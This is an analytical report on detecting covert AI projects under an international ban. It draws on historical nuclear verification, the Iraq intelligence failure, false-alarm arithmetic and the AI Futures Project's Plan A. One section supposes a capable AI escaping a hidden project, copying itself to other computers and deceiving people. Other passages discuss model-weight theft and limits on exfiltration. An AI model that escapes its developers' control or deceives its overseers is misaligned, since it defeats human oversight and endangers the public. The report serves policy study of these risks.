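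Dual-use equipment makes both nuclear weapons programs and AI development harder to detect. Iraq's suppliers often did not know what their products were for. Once assembled, though, a row of uranium separators has no plausible civilian purpose, while an AI cluster has many. The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer parallel to AI development because its laboratories resembled a real pharmaceutical industry, and it stayed hidden longer than any of the nuclear plants.

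AI chips come from far fewer factories than laboratory equipment or steel, so a regime can count them in a way that nobody could count Iraq's purchases. Using such counts, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million H100-equivalents may have no traceable owner, so a hidden cluster could be roughly that large at most. This limit rules out very little, because a project could be dangerous with a small fraction of that amount.

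Electricity use may not reveal a secret AI project to inspectors. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, enough for about 130,000 H100s, and its power supply was one of the clues that eventually gave it away, but nobody outside had drawn the right conclusion before the war. A small AI project would need far less power. The 80 H100s that could reach the MIRI limit in a year would draw about 100 kilowatts, roughly what a centrifuge plant might need to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. For larger sites, Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors can generate over a hundred megawatts, so a state might power a hidden data center without using the public grid.

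The difference in speed between nuclear and AI projects may matter most. Setting aside Syria's uranium stock, the programs in the table stayed hidden for a median of four years. Several were still unfinished when outsiders found them, because reactors and enrichment plants take so long to build. A project with 1,000 H100s could perform 1e24 FLOP in about four weeks. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 81-fold in four years. A discovery rate that was good enough for nuclear projects could therefore be far too low for AI.

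### What writers on AI verification conclude

Baker is cautiously optimistic about rules for training on thousands of specialized chips. Governments accepted foreign inspectors near some of their most sensitive nuclear sites, so he thinks they might accept similar access to data centers if engineers could protect the secrets inside. He also sees value in mandatory declarations even when a state lies, because a detailed lie, such as Syria's story about the barite, gives inspectors more to check.

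Scher is more pessimistic about secret research, which he thinks would be harder to detect than past weapons programs because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. The two views are compatible because Baker's argument covers industrial-scale training, while Scher is concerned with work that could take place in an ordinary office.

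In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), nuclear experts Panda and James McKeon warn against copying the IAEA too directly. They point out that the agency checks whether a civilian nuclear industry stays civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check limits on each other's weapons. AI proposals often mix the two. Panda and McKeon also argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they caution against planning around the worst case. That advice is hard to apply to a ban whose supporters believe a single missed project could be catastrophic.

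Technology could make secret weapons programs easier or harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a contest between tools that help states hide nuclear work and tools that help others find it, and concludes that rapid AI progress makes the outcome very uncertain. AI can help analysts search satellite images and trade records, but it can also replace some of the specialists whose recruitment or defection might have exposed a program.

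Perhaps the clearest practical lesson concerns which detection methods to use. Baker and colleagues rely on people and intelligence agencies for half of their six layers and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement, which fits how these programs were discovered. Baker also recommends starting with a limited inspection system whose powers can grow, because every strong nuclear system followed a weaker one. The nuclear regime improved mainly because it had failed embarrassingly in Iraq, and the Additional Protocol came six years later. An AI regime would have to acquire similar powers before its first serious failure, when the political case for them would be much weaker.

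## When an accusation is false

A regime that hunts for covert AI projects could wrongly conclude that a data center is hosting one. Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake about Iraq. They had badly underestimated its nuclear program before 1991, but in 2002 they overestimated its weapons programs, and a few months later the United States and its allies invaded over weapons Iraq no longer had. More than 4,000 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war that followed.

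### The case against Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under inspection. The inspectors left in 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating, and American agencies then knew very little about its activities. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, to find out why the agencies had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons. The commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq traces much of the failure to two pieces of evidence.

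An Iraqi chemical engineer who had gone abroad, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him would not give the Americans direct access to him.

The other was a shipment of strong aluminum tubes. In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy them in large numbers. The CIA thought they were rotors for centrifuges that would enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for 81-millimeter rockets.

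The agencies combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002. UN inspectors returned the next month and carried out more than 700 inspections. On March 7, 2003, their leaders told the Security Council that they had found no revived nuclear program and no mobile weapons plants, but that Iraq still had not accounted for all its old chemical and biological stocks. They asked for several more months. The invasion began 13 days later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country until September 2004.

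| Claim in the 2002 estimate | Main evidence | UN inspectors, March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program | Aluminum tubes | Tubes probably for rockets | No attempt after 1991; tubes best explained by rockets |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants | Curveball | No mobile plants found | No stocks or mobile plants found |
| Iraq probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons | Missing old stocks, satellite images of trucks | A few old, empty warheads | No substantial stocks |
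| Iraq had missiles that exceeded UN range limits | Missile tests | Confirmed | Confirmed |

### Bad evidence

Curveball had invented his story. He claimed to have witnessed an accident at a biological weapons plant, but travel records showed he had been out of Iraq at the time. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile plants used. The agencies thought three other people had confirmed his account, each in a single report. One of the three later took his story back. Military intelligence had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, which analysts used again in the October estimate.

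Documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were also false. The American embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, and the CIA took more than six months to examine them properly. When the IAEA obtained them, it recognized the forgery immediately. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

Britain relied on weak informants too. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler report, criticized Britain's "over-reliance" on questionable human sources, according to the Arms Control Association. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, adds that British intelligence believed a source who described glass spheres of poison gas, even after noticing that they closely resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

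### Untested assumptions

Better sources alone might not have corrected the estimate, because most agencies misread the evidence they already had on the tubes. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to produce one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

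Because Iraq had hidden weapons before, analysts at first reasonably believed it was probably hiding them again. Over time they stopped testing that belief. They dismissed Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a cover story and suggested that the wall in the satellite images might be a temporary structure to fool them.

A simple rule of probability shows what was wrong with this reasoning:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent).

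Iraq would have said that the tubes were for rockets whether it was guilty or innocent. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and the denial should have barely changed the odds. Analysts instead treated it as a sign of guilt. The WMD Commission found that in 12 years the agencies had not produced one analysis of whether Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, might have destroyed his weapons.

### Political pressure

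The influence of politics is harder to establish. The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure. But it relied heavily on the analysts' own statements, and its mandate did not cover how political leaders had used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argues that nobody could therefore tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard.

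The commission itself describes a climate that discouraged doubt. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but still endorsed, on thin evidence, the claim that the nuclear program had been revived. One of its analysts admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict that claim. Two analysts who pressed for corrections after the invasion had to leave the CIA's center for weapons intelligence.

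Jervis notes that neither the American nor the British agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq finally cooperated and inspectors still found no weapons programs. He conjectures that American intelligence officers had concluded by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious work on the question. If he is right, leaders can distort an assessment by deciding before the evidence is in, even if they never ask anyone to change it.

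Leaders also made the evidence sound stronger than it was. The British government published a dossier in September 2002 that left out its intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence. RFE/RL (2004) reports that Butler criticized both the omission and a prominent claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes. But he found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute.

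### Why Iraq looked guilty

Saddam had hoped to keep some of his weapons after the Gulf War. When the first inspections were more thorough than he expected, he ordered his officials to destroy the hidden stocks in July 1991. They did it secretly and kept no proper records, so Iraq could not later prove that it had destroyed them. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled the country, and Iraq released a large collection of documents it had been hiding. The documents made inspectors more suspicious because they confirmed that Iraq had been lying.

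Saddam also wanted his enemies to believe that he still had weapons. Charles Duelfer, the head of the Iraq Survey Group, testified that Saddam thought chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran in the 1980s and had helped stop the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association. A fully successful inspection would have shown Iran that Iraq was weak, so Saddam tried to cooperate enough to end the UN's economic sanctions while leaving some doubt. He did not tell his own generals that the weapons were gone until late 2002, and some still did not believe it.

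According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report, Saddam Hussein meant to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons after the sanctions ended. He also had little reason to expect a reward for honesty. Jervis observes that the United States and Britain never tried to assure him he could stay in power if he disarmed.

Baker and colleagues describe a proposal that a regime could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. Iraq's behavior is a problem for this proposal because a government might obstruct inspectors to hide an AI project, a military secret or an embarrassing lack of computing power. A company that scrapped 5,000 old accelerators without records or witnesses would, like Iraq, be unable to prove that it no longer had them.

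### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States settled a similar suspicion about North Korea by inspecting the site. In August 1998, American newspapers reported that satellites had found a huge underground excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Officials feared it would hold a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, either of which would have broken the 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production.

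North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans in, and the United States promised a step toward better relations. The United States also sent large amounts of food aid but denied that this was payment. In May a team of about 14 Americans spent several days at the site and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the tunnels were the wrong shape for a reactor and poorly designed for plutonium extraction, but that North Korea might be able to adapt them for that purpose later. A second team visited a year later and found no important change.

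The inspection prevented a crisis, but it covered only one site and did not rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in North Korea. The country never convincingly explained the tunnels, and at about the same time it was buying centrifuge technology from the Khan network. The nine-month delay between the first reports and the visit would matter more for AI chips, which are much easier to move than a reactor.

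### False alarms when violations are rare

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if few of the sites it checks are guilty. Suppose a regime examines 1,000 sites, of which 5 hold covert projects. Its test catches 90% of the guilty sites and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones:

true alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 995 × 0.02 = 19.9

share of alarms that are right = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 19.9) ≈ 18%.

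A flagged site is more than four times as likely to be innocent as guilty, but an official who hears that the test is "90% accurate" may assume the site is almost certainly guilty. For 90% of flagged sites to be guilty, without the test catching fewer guilty sites, the regime would have to cut the share of innocent sites it flags from 2% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Adding a second test is usually easier. If inspectors apply another test of the same quality to the flagged sites, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 4 guilty sites and 0.4 innocent ones fail both. The share of correct accusations rises to 91%, but the regime now misses about one covert project in five instead of one in ten.

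As with detection methods, the gain from using several tests disappears if they share the same errors. Curveball's hundred reports should have counted as one source, but the WMD Commission warns that a daily stream of such reports can feel like confirmation.

### Why AI accusations would be harder to check

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military uses of a technology affects arms control. For AI chips, the overlap is almost complete. All the American agencies agreed that Iraq's tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as evidence of what Iraq intended. Almost any large cluster of accelerators could train a prohibited model, so analysts could easily make the same mistake about thousands of ordinary data centers.

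Much of the evidence would also be secret. A government that learned of a project from a spy or a hacked network might refuse to show its proof, as Curveball's handlers refused to give other agencies direct access to him. Other members could then not tell whether the charge was true, and the accused could dismiss it as an invention even if it was. Fabrication is a particular risk because a company or state could gain from an investigation that closed a rival's data center. Modern AI can produce server logs, invoices and recorded conversations that are much more convincing than the Niger forgeries.

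The arguments over DeepSeek's chips show how quickly an accusation can become confused. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred from China. DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, but its figure included H800s and another chip designed to comply with the export rules.

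The two totals do not conflict, since one describes a single training run and the other a company's whole stock. Whether anyone broke the law depends on whether the chips were H100s or H800s. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, while Nvidia replied that its review had found lawfully acquired H800s. Will DePue's test of model weights cannot distinguish the two chips, because both have the same number of cores. A capable model is also weak evidence of hidden hardware, since the developer may have used better methods or rented chips abroad legally.

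### How much proof to require

The right standard of proof depends on what the regime plans to do. If p is the chance that a suspect is guilty, acting makes sense when

p > W ÷ (W + L),

where W is the harm of acting against an innocent suspect and L is the loss prevented by acting against a guilty one. Suppose stopping a covert project is worth 100 units. An unnecessary inspection that costs 1 unit is justified when the chance of guilt exceeds about 1%. An air strike that would do 100 units of harm to an innocent country needs a chance above 50%. A single alarm in the example above, with an 18% chance of being right, therefore justifies an inspection but not a strike.

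People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would set L far higher. At 10,000 units, the same formula would justify a strike at a 1% chance of guilt, and the regime would bomb about 20 innocent sites to hit 4 or 5 guilty ones. Panda and James McKeon warn that governments find worst cases harder to set aside as the possible consequences grow. But the formula compares a strike with doing nothing. If inspectors can enter within days and the project needs months, then compared with inspecting, an immediate strike prevents only the risk that the project finishes or escapes before they arrive. Even someone who fears extinction should then usually prefer to inspect first.

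### Fairer procedures

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already has a procedure for accusations. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The executive council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters vote. The accused state must record all vehicles leaving the site soon after the inspectors arrive, and must give them some access inside within 108 hours. The state may cover secret equipment, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its innocence by other means. An accuser who abuses the procedure may have to pay for the inspection. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, which suggests that governments may hesitate to accuse each other even when they have the right to.

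An AI regime could copy most of these rules and combine them with a series of responses that get harsher as the evidence improves:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One unexplained signal, such as unusual power use | Confidential request for an explanation |
| Two independent signals, or a refusal to explain | Inspection within days, with a watch on the exits |
| Chips or records that contradict a declaration | Shutdown of the site and suspension of chip supplies |
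| Confirmed prohibited work that the state will not stop | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that members agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences are. This would make it harder for a powerful accuser to raise the penalty during a crisis. The paper also proposes panels of experts that both sides trust, which could keep their methods secret while publishing their conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

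A panel could see raw intelligence that a government would not show the accused. Iraq's record suggests that the panel should know whether several reports come from one person, and that any agency that discovers a fabrication should have to withdraw every report based on it. The panel should also write down the best innocent explanation and look for evidence that would distinguish it from guilt. The IAEA did roughly this work in 2003 and was right about both the tubes and the Niger documents. The United States invaded anyway, so a panel protects an innocent country only if powerful member states are willing to wait for its findings.

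A country's right to clear itself by inspection helps most when the accusation is specific. Inspectors can establish that a certain building holds no accelerators, or that its 2,000 chips match the register. Jervis doubts that inspections could have proved that Iraq had no weapons anywhere, even if they had lasted longer. No country could prove that it has no hidden AI chips anywhere either, so an accuser should have to name a site, a shipment or a group of chips.

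### The cost of waiting

Every safeguard also gives a guilty developer more time. In 108 hours, 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.6e23 FLOP, a sixth of the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. In the nine months it took to get into Kumchang-ri, they could perform more than nine times that limit. Daley points out that a regime gets no useful warning if it detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

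The regime could reduce this cost by requiring a suspected site to switch off its chips until inspectors had finished. At $2 per chip per hour, compensating an innocent owner of 1,000 H100s for 108 hours would cost about $216,000. The regime could afford to do this often, although a hospital or a bank might need an exemption. A shutdown order would not help if the state refused it or if nobody knew where the chips were. Sharing the evidence is also risky because it may show the owner which informant to arrest or which signal to hide.

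A past mistake can also delay action on a true accusation. In 2007 Israel showed American leaders evidence of the reactor at Al Kibar and asked them to bomb it. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush declined, and Israel bombed the site itself. Dick Cheney, his vice president, later wrote that the bad intelligence on Iraq had made his colleagues reluctant.

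## Whether a large lead makes hidden rivals harmless

An unfinished reactor in Syria posed little immediate threat to the United States, so Bush could decline to bomb it at little risk to the country. Supporters of an authorized project can hope that covert AI projects will pose as little threat. If the legal developers stay far enough ahead, they would always have stronger systems and better defenses, so a small hidden project could not threaten them even if nobody ever found it.

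If a large lead made small secret projects tolerable, the standard for detection would be much lower. The regime would have to catch only projects with enough chips to close the gap, which are also the easiest to find.

### The arms control standard

Arms control has long worked this way. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the debate over the treaty, describes effective verification as the ability to detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles would make little difference between countries with thousands of nuclear warheads.

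The IAEA has a similar goal for civilian nuclear programs. Panda and James McKeon describe it as timely detection of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material. For plutonium, the agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

The standard had critics during the Cold War. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says that earlier agreements wrongly assumed, among other things, that secret violations brought only insignificant advantages. Its main counterexample is the SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile that it considers a violation of the SALT II treaty of 1979. The Soviet Union claimed that the missile was a permitted update of an older one. American intelligence had seen the SS-25, so the case is better evidence of the difficulty of responding to a violation than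 of the danger of missing one.

An AI regime could define a significant violation in chips:

significant number = compute needed for a dangerous system ÷ (compute per chip per year × years needed to detect and respond).

If a dangerous system takes 5e27 FLOP to train and the regime needs a year to find and stop a project, the significant number, meaning the chips needed to finish training in that time, is about 400,000 H100s. If detection takes four years, the median for the secret weapons programs described earlier, it is about 100,000. The IAEA can keep its 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the 400,000 figure would drop to about 5,000 in four years, and the regime would have to keep lowering its threshold.

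A significant violation may also be hard to recognize. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A notes that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each side knows the other can detect it. An AI project gives no such signal. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree about how dangerous a system is, and they could spend much of the available response time arguing.

### What the hidden chips could train

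The MIRI researcher's guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a serious search is the best available starting point. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP to train. The table shows how long hidden stocks of various sizes would need for a training run that large, using the earlier rate of about 1.3e22 FLOP per H100 per year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP per year | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
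|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3e26 | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 3.8e26 | 16 months |
| 300,000 | 3.8e27 | 7 weeks |
| 500,000 | 6.3e27 | 4 weeks |

A real project would be slower because it would need compute for experiments and failed runs, might have to divide its chips among many sites, and probably would not control everything that inspectors missed. Even so, most of these stocks could produce a model on the scale of a leading 2025 model within two years, and the largest could do so in a month.

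### A halted frontier and a moving one

Suppose every legal developer stops at 5e26 FLOP. A project with 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in four years of continuous training, even without better methods. A project with 500,000 H100s would pass it almost at once and keep going. Even if a ban slowed research to a third of its recent pace and 5% of the hidden chips failed each year, after ten years the larger project could still do a one-year run equivalent to about 300 times the legal limit. A regime that halts development therefore can't rely on a lead and has to find the hidden chips.

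Under Plan A, legal developers' compute keeps growing. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. In one branch, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000, so the legal developers have 200 times as much research compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, calculates from the plan's figures that the world's stock grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If the hidden stock and the research share stayed the same, the ratio would be 20,000 by 2033 and 2 million by 2040.

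However, the legal developers would not use all this compute to build stronger models. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and spend the following years on alignment and other problems. During that pause, the capability level a covert project has to match would stay fixed, as it would under a halt. The legal side would still have far more AI systems at work and better defenses, but its models would no longer be steadily improving.

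MAGIC would have the same weakness whenever its builders stopped because of safety concerns, and it might not have a large population of deployed AI systems to fall back on.

### Plan A's model of a covert project

Plan A estimates that a project with 1.5% of a government's compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. This seems surprising at first, because the AI Futures Project expects that without a deal, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030, only a year after the scenario's deal begins.

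The explanation is mostly the shortage of chips. In a list of open research questions, AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives its best guess that cutting research compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Applied repeatedly, the rule is

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the compute ratio).

A project with 1.5% of the compute, or 1/67 of the total, would be about 26 times slower, so an explosion that would take one year with all the compute would take the hidden project about 26 years. The ends of the range give 10 and 44 years, which is consistent with the plan's estimate. This simple calculation extends a rule about one tenfold cut in compute to almost two such cuts. The AI Futures Project also says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

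The size of the hidden stock is also uncertain. A commenter on the same list quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects, which considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal and facing competent American enforcement. That effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That is three times the top of MIRI's range and close to the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. With that much compute, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten days.

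The commenter also cites an estimate that a human brain performs about 1e15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100. The hidden chips might therefore match the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains. Such estimates vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to make a chip learn as efficiently as a person. But the comparison suggests that covert projects' shortage of chips protects the legal developers only while AI needs far more computation than a brain. The AI Futures Project replied that this favors Plan A, its proposal to limit algorithms and expand legal compute, because covert projects get new algorithms but not new chips.

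Plan A also depends on controlling two shortcuts available to a hidden project, theft and distillation. In the scenario, the participating governments quickly become confident that nobody can steal their models' weights, and they resume building stronger models in January 2030. If they were unsure, they could stay paused longer, but they would eventually have to agree on whether theft is possible. The AI Futures Project wants better ways to limit what a hidden project could learn by distilling legal models.

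Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. His estimate covers all causes, not just covert projects.

### How better methods help followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the source of the "access effect" described earlier, also describes a performance effect. When a new method helps followers catch up, it lets a leader with more chips go further too. The leader therefore usually discovers new dangers first and has some time to prepare before others catch up.

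How much time depends on the pace of research as well as the number of chips. If a covert project has 67 times less compute and uses the same methods as everyone else, it reaches the leader's *present* level after

years = ln(67) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in methods).

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the covert project would reach today's level in under four years, and at a third of that pace it would take more than eleven. This does not contradict Plan A's estimate, because a project that reaches today's level has not necessarily started an intelligence explosion. But it shows how much the estimate depends on holding back algorithmic progress. A larger legal stock would not lengthen either time, because the covert project is catching up to a level the leader has already reached.

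Plan A's rules on openness make this harder. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring skills after release. Researchers everywhere see the result, and the American and Chinese leaders eventually agree to ban its use. The scenario calls the breakthrough a potential "huge gift" to covert projects, which could use it despite the ban.

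Scale-dependent methods, which give large gains only on large clusters, would help covert projects much less. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which agrees with experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Barnett found that researchers had used little compute to develop most of the methods he examined. This is compatible with the experiments, since a team can discover a method on a small cluster even if it helps mainly on a large one.

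Current lags between developers are much shorter than a decade. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. These followers work openly, buy or rent many chips and can study the leaders' products, so a hidden project that trained its own models would probably be further behind.

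A covert project would not have to train its own model, however. If someone publishes a model's weights four months after the leader reaches the same level, the project can run that model the same day. Plan A would therefore ban new advanced open-weight models. In its exchange with the critic, the AI Futures Project wrote that the plan would still "work OK" without the ban, meaning better than the alternatives proposed so far. Dropping the ban would weaken the argument that a large lead makes hidden rivals harmless, because published weights would cut a hidden project's lag to a few months.

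### Attacks that need no superiority

A lead protects people only if the stronger side can stop the weaker one from doing harm. It often can in a conventional war, but a group that released a dangerous pathogen could cause harm without being better at biology than the people trying to treat the disease. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infection would become about a million in 60 days. In 2020, the first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials received its first authorization about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

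Compute ratios don't measure how quickly defenses can be put in place. More capable legal AI could cut vaccine design to days, but factories and clinics would still need time to make and deliver the vaccine. The lead would help most if governments had used it before an outbreak to build early detection systems for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and clean the air in public buildings. Similarly, a legal model may find a flaw in hospital software months before a hidden model does, but the hospital stays vulnerable to cyberattack until someone installs the repair.

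Plan A assumes a very large defense budget. The AI Futures Project says it still has to work out how to spend $100 trillion on defense against biological, cyber and other threats in the mid-2030s. A regime that stopped AI development would lack the extra wealth and more capable systems for such a program, although the AI that attackers could copy would also be less advanced.

### A hidden system that escapes its makers

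The comparison of chips also depends on the covert project controlling what it builds. A hidden project would have fewer safety researchers than a legal one, no outside reviewers and a strong reason to hurry before someone found it. If it lost control of a capable system, that system might copy itself to other computers, including legal ones, and would then no longer be limited to the project's chips.

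The legal developers' stronger systems might contain the escaped one. They could search for its copies, repair the software flaws it exploited and warn people about its attempts to deceive them. This would require the escaped system to be weaker, which a large lead provides, but it would also require the legal systems to be reliable and already at work in the right places. For those who fear any uncontrolled superintelligence, the lead is useful only if it prevents a covert project from building one. Even a larger number of human-level systems might not be enough to contain a superintelligence once it existed. Alexander acknowledges that Plan A's methods for controlling AI would fail against a true superintelligence.

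### Theft from the leader

A covert project that stole the leader's model could skip training, the stage at which such a project is weakest. By the earlier estimate of 100 copies per H100, 10,000 hidden H100s could run a million copies, though a larger model would reduce that number. The project would have the leader's capability immediately and could use the copies for research.

A large lead makes theft a bigger problem because a more advanced model is a more valuable target. If dozens of companies legally work at the frontier, thieves also have many places to steal from. A single authorized project would have fewer places to protect, but one successful theft would give away everything.

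Plan A would keep models in data centers with so little outside bandwidth that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives. To make copying a one-terabyte model take 20 years, a site could send out only about 1,600 bytes per second, enough text for perhaps eight users at a time. A data center that served millions of customers would need far more bandwidth, so its operators would have to inspect outgoing traffic for hidden data as well as limit it. Isolated research sites could stay within the limit more easily.

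### A lead that nobody uses

The authorized side may also decide not to turn its lead into military strength. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the United States and China should agree to limit weapons based on advanced AI. If they agreed to limits, a country that secretly built such weapons could gain an advantage despite having much less compute. Without limits, the legal projects could start the arms race that the deal was supposed to prevent.

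One compromise would be to develop only defenses, such as better protection for computer networks. That would help against many threats, but the line between defense and offense is often unclear, since both repairing and attacking software start with finding its flaws. Rivals would also have to trust each other not to use defensive work as cover for offensive work. A single authorized project would also have to settle who may order it to act. If its members could not agree during a crisis, its superior systems would go unused while a rival used a hidden one.

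### Running a supervised shadow project

MIRI has discussed a supervised "shadow" project that would give a regime that halted development some evidence of what hidden chips could achieve. If the shadow team stayed well below dangerous capabilities, the regime could concentrate on larger violations. If the team advanced quickly, the regime would have reason to search harder or lower its limit on unmonitored chips.

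The size of the shadow project would be hard to choose because MIRI's guesses about hidden chip stocks differ by a factor of 50. If the shadow project had only as many chips as the covert one, it would give no advance warning, since both would finish at about the same time. If a covert project needed four years for a run with 10,000 H100s, a shadow project with 20,000 could do the run in two, which would leave two years to respond but would also create the dangerous system sooner.

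The result would also be only a rough guide. A covert team might have better researchers, a stolen model or a method the shadow team never found, so hidden projects could still be dangerous even if the shadow team failed. If it succeeded, it would create new methods and weights for others to steal. The regime could reduce this risk by having the team stop at early signs of danger and use smaller experiments to estimate what further work would achieve, though such estimates have often been wrong for new AI capabilities. Under Plan A, the regime would learn less from a shadow project because legal developers already show what current methods can do, but the project could still test how well those methods work on few chips.

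### The danger in idle compute

Davidson objects that Plan A's large lead could itself become dangerous. The plan holds back software while building enormous numbers of chips, and if the deal broke down, someone could quickly redirect those chips to AI research. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, the extra compute would make an explosion 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

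A violator could also use every banned algorithm at once, because companies must publish their methods, including those that the participating governments have banned. Any large legal participant could therefore break the deal and win within days, using the same chips that keep small hidden projects harmless. A government might break the deal because it fears that another will do so first.

Plan A's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. American chips would be in Mongolia and Chinese chips in Canada, where the other side could destroy them. The chips would also stop working without regular permission messages from the rival. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and respond within days, or that they would choose to. China would lose its own data centers if it destroyed America's, and by then the violator might already have copied its new model elsewhere.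 A strike on declared sites would also leave covert projects intact, and they would hold a larger share of the remaining compute.

He suggests considering the opposite approach, in which governments stop building chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would leave less idle compute for anyone to seize. But software improvements, unlike additional chips, leak to covert projects, so hidden rivals would become stronger. Better security, methods that depend on large scale, and software designed for the legal projects' chips could limit this. Larger models may also be safer because they can reason in text that people can read, while efficient smaller ones may reason in internal numbers that nobody can follow.

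Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would begin with software, because governments could add chips later and would be very reluctant to destroy data centers they had already built. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of its plan based on limiting compute deserves study and would be easier to enforce. One commenter on its scenario thinks heavily restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if research on algorithms continued.

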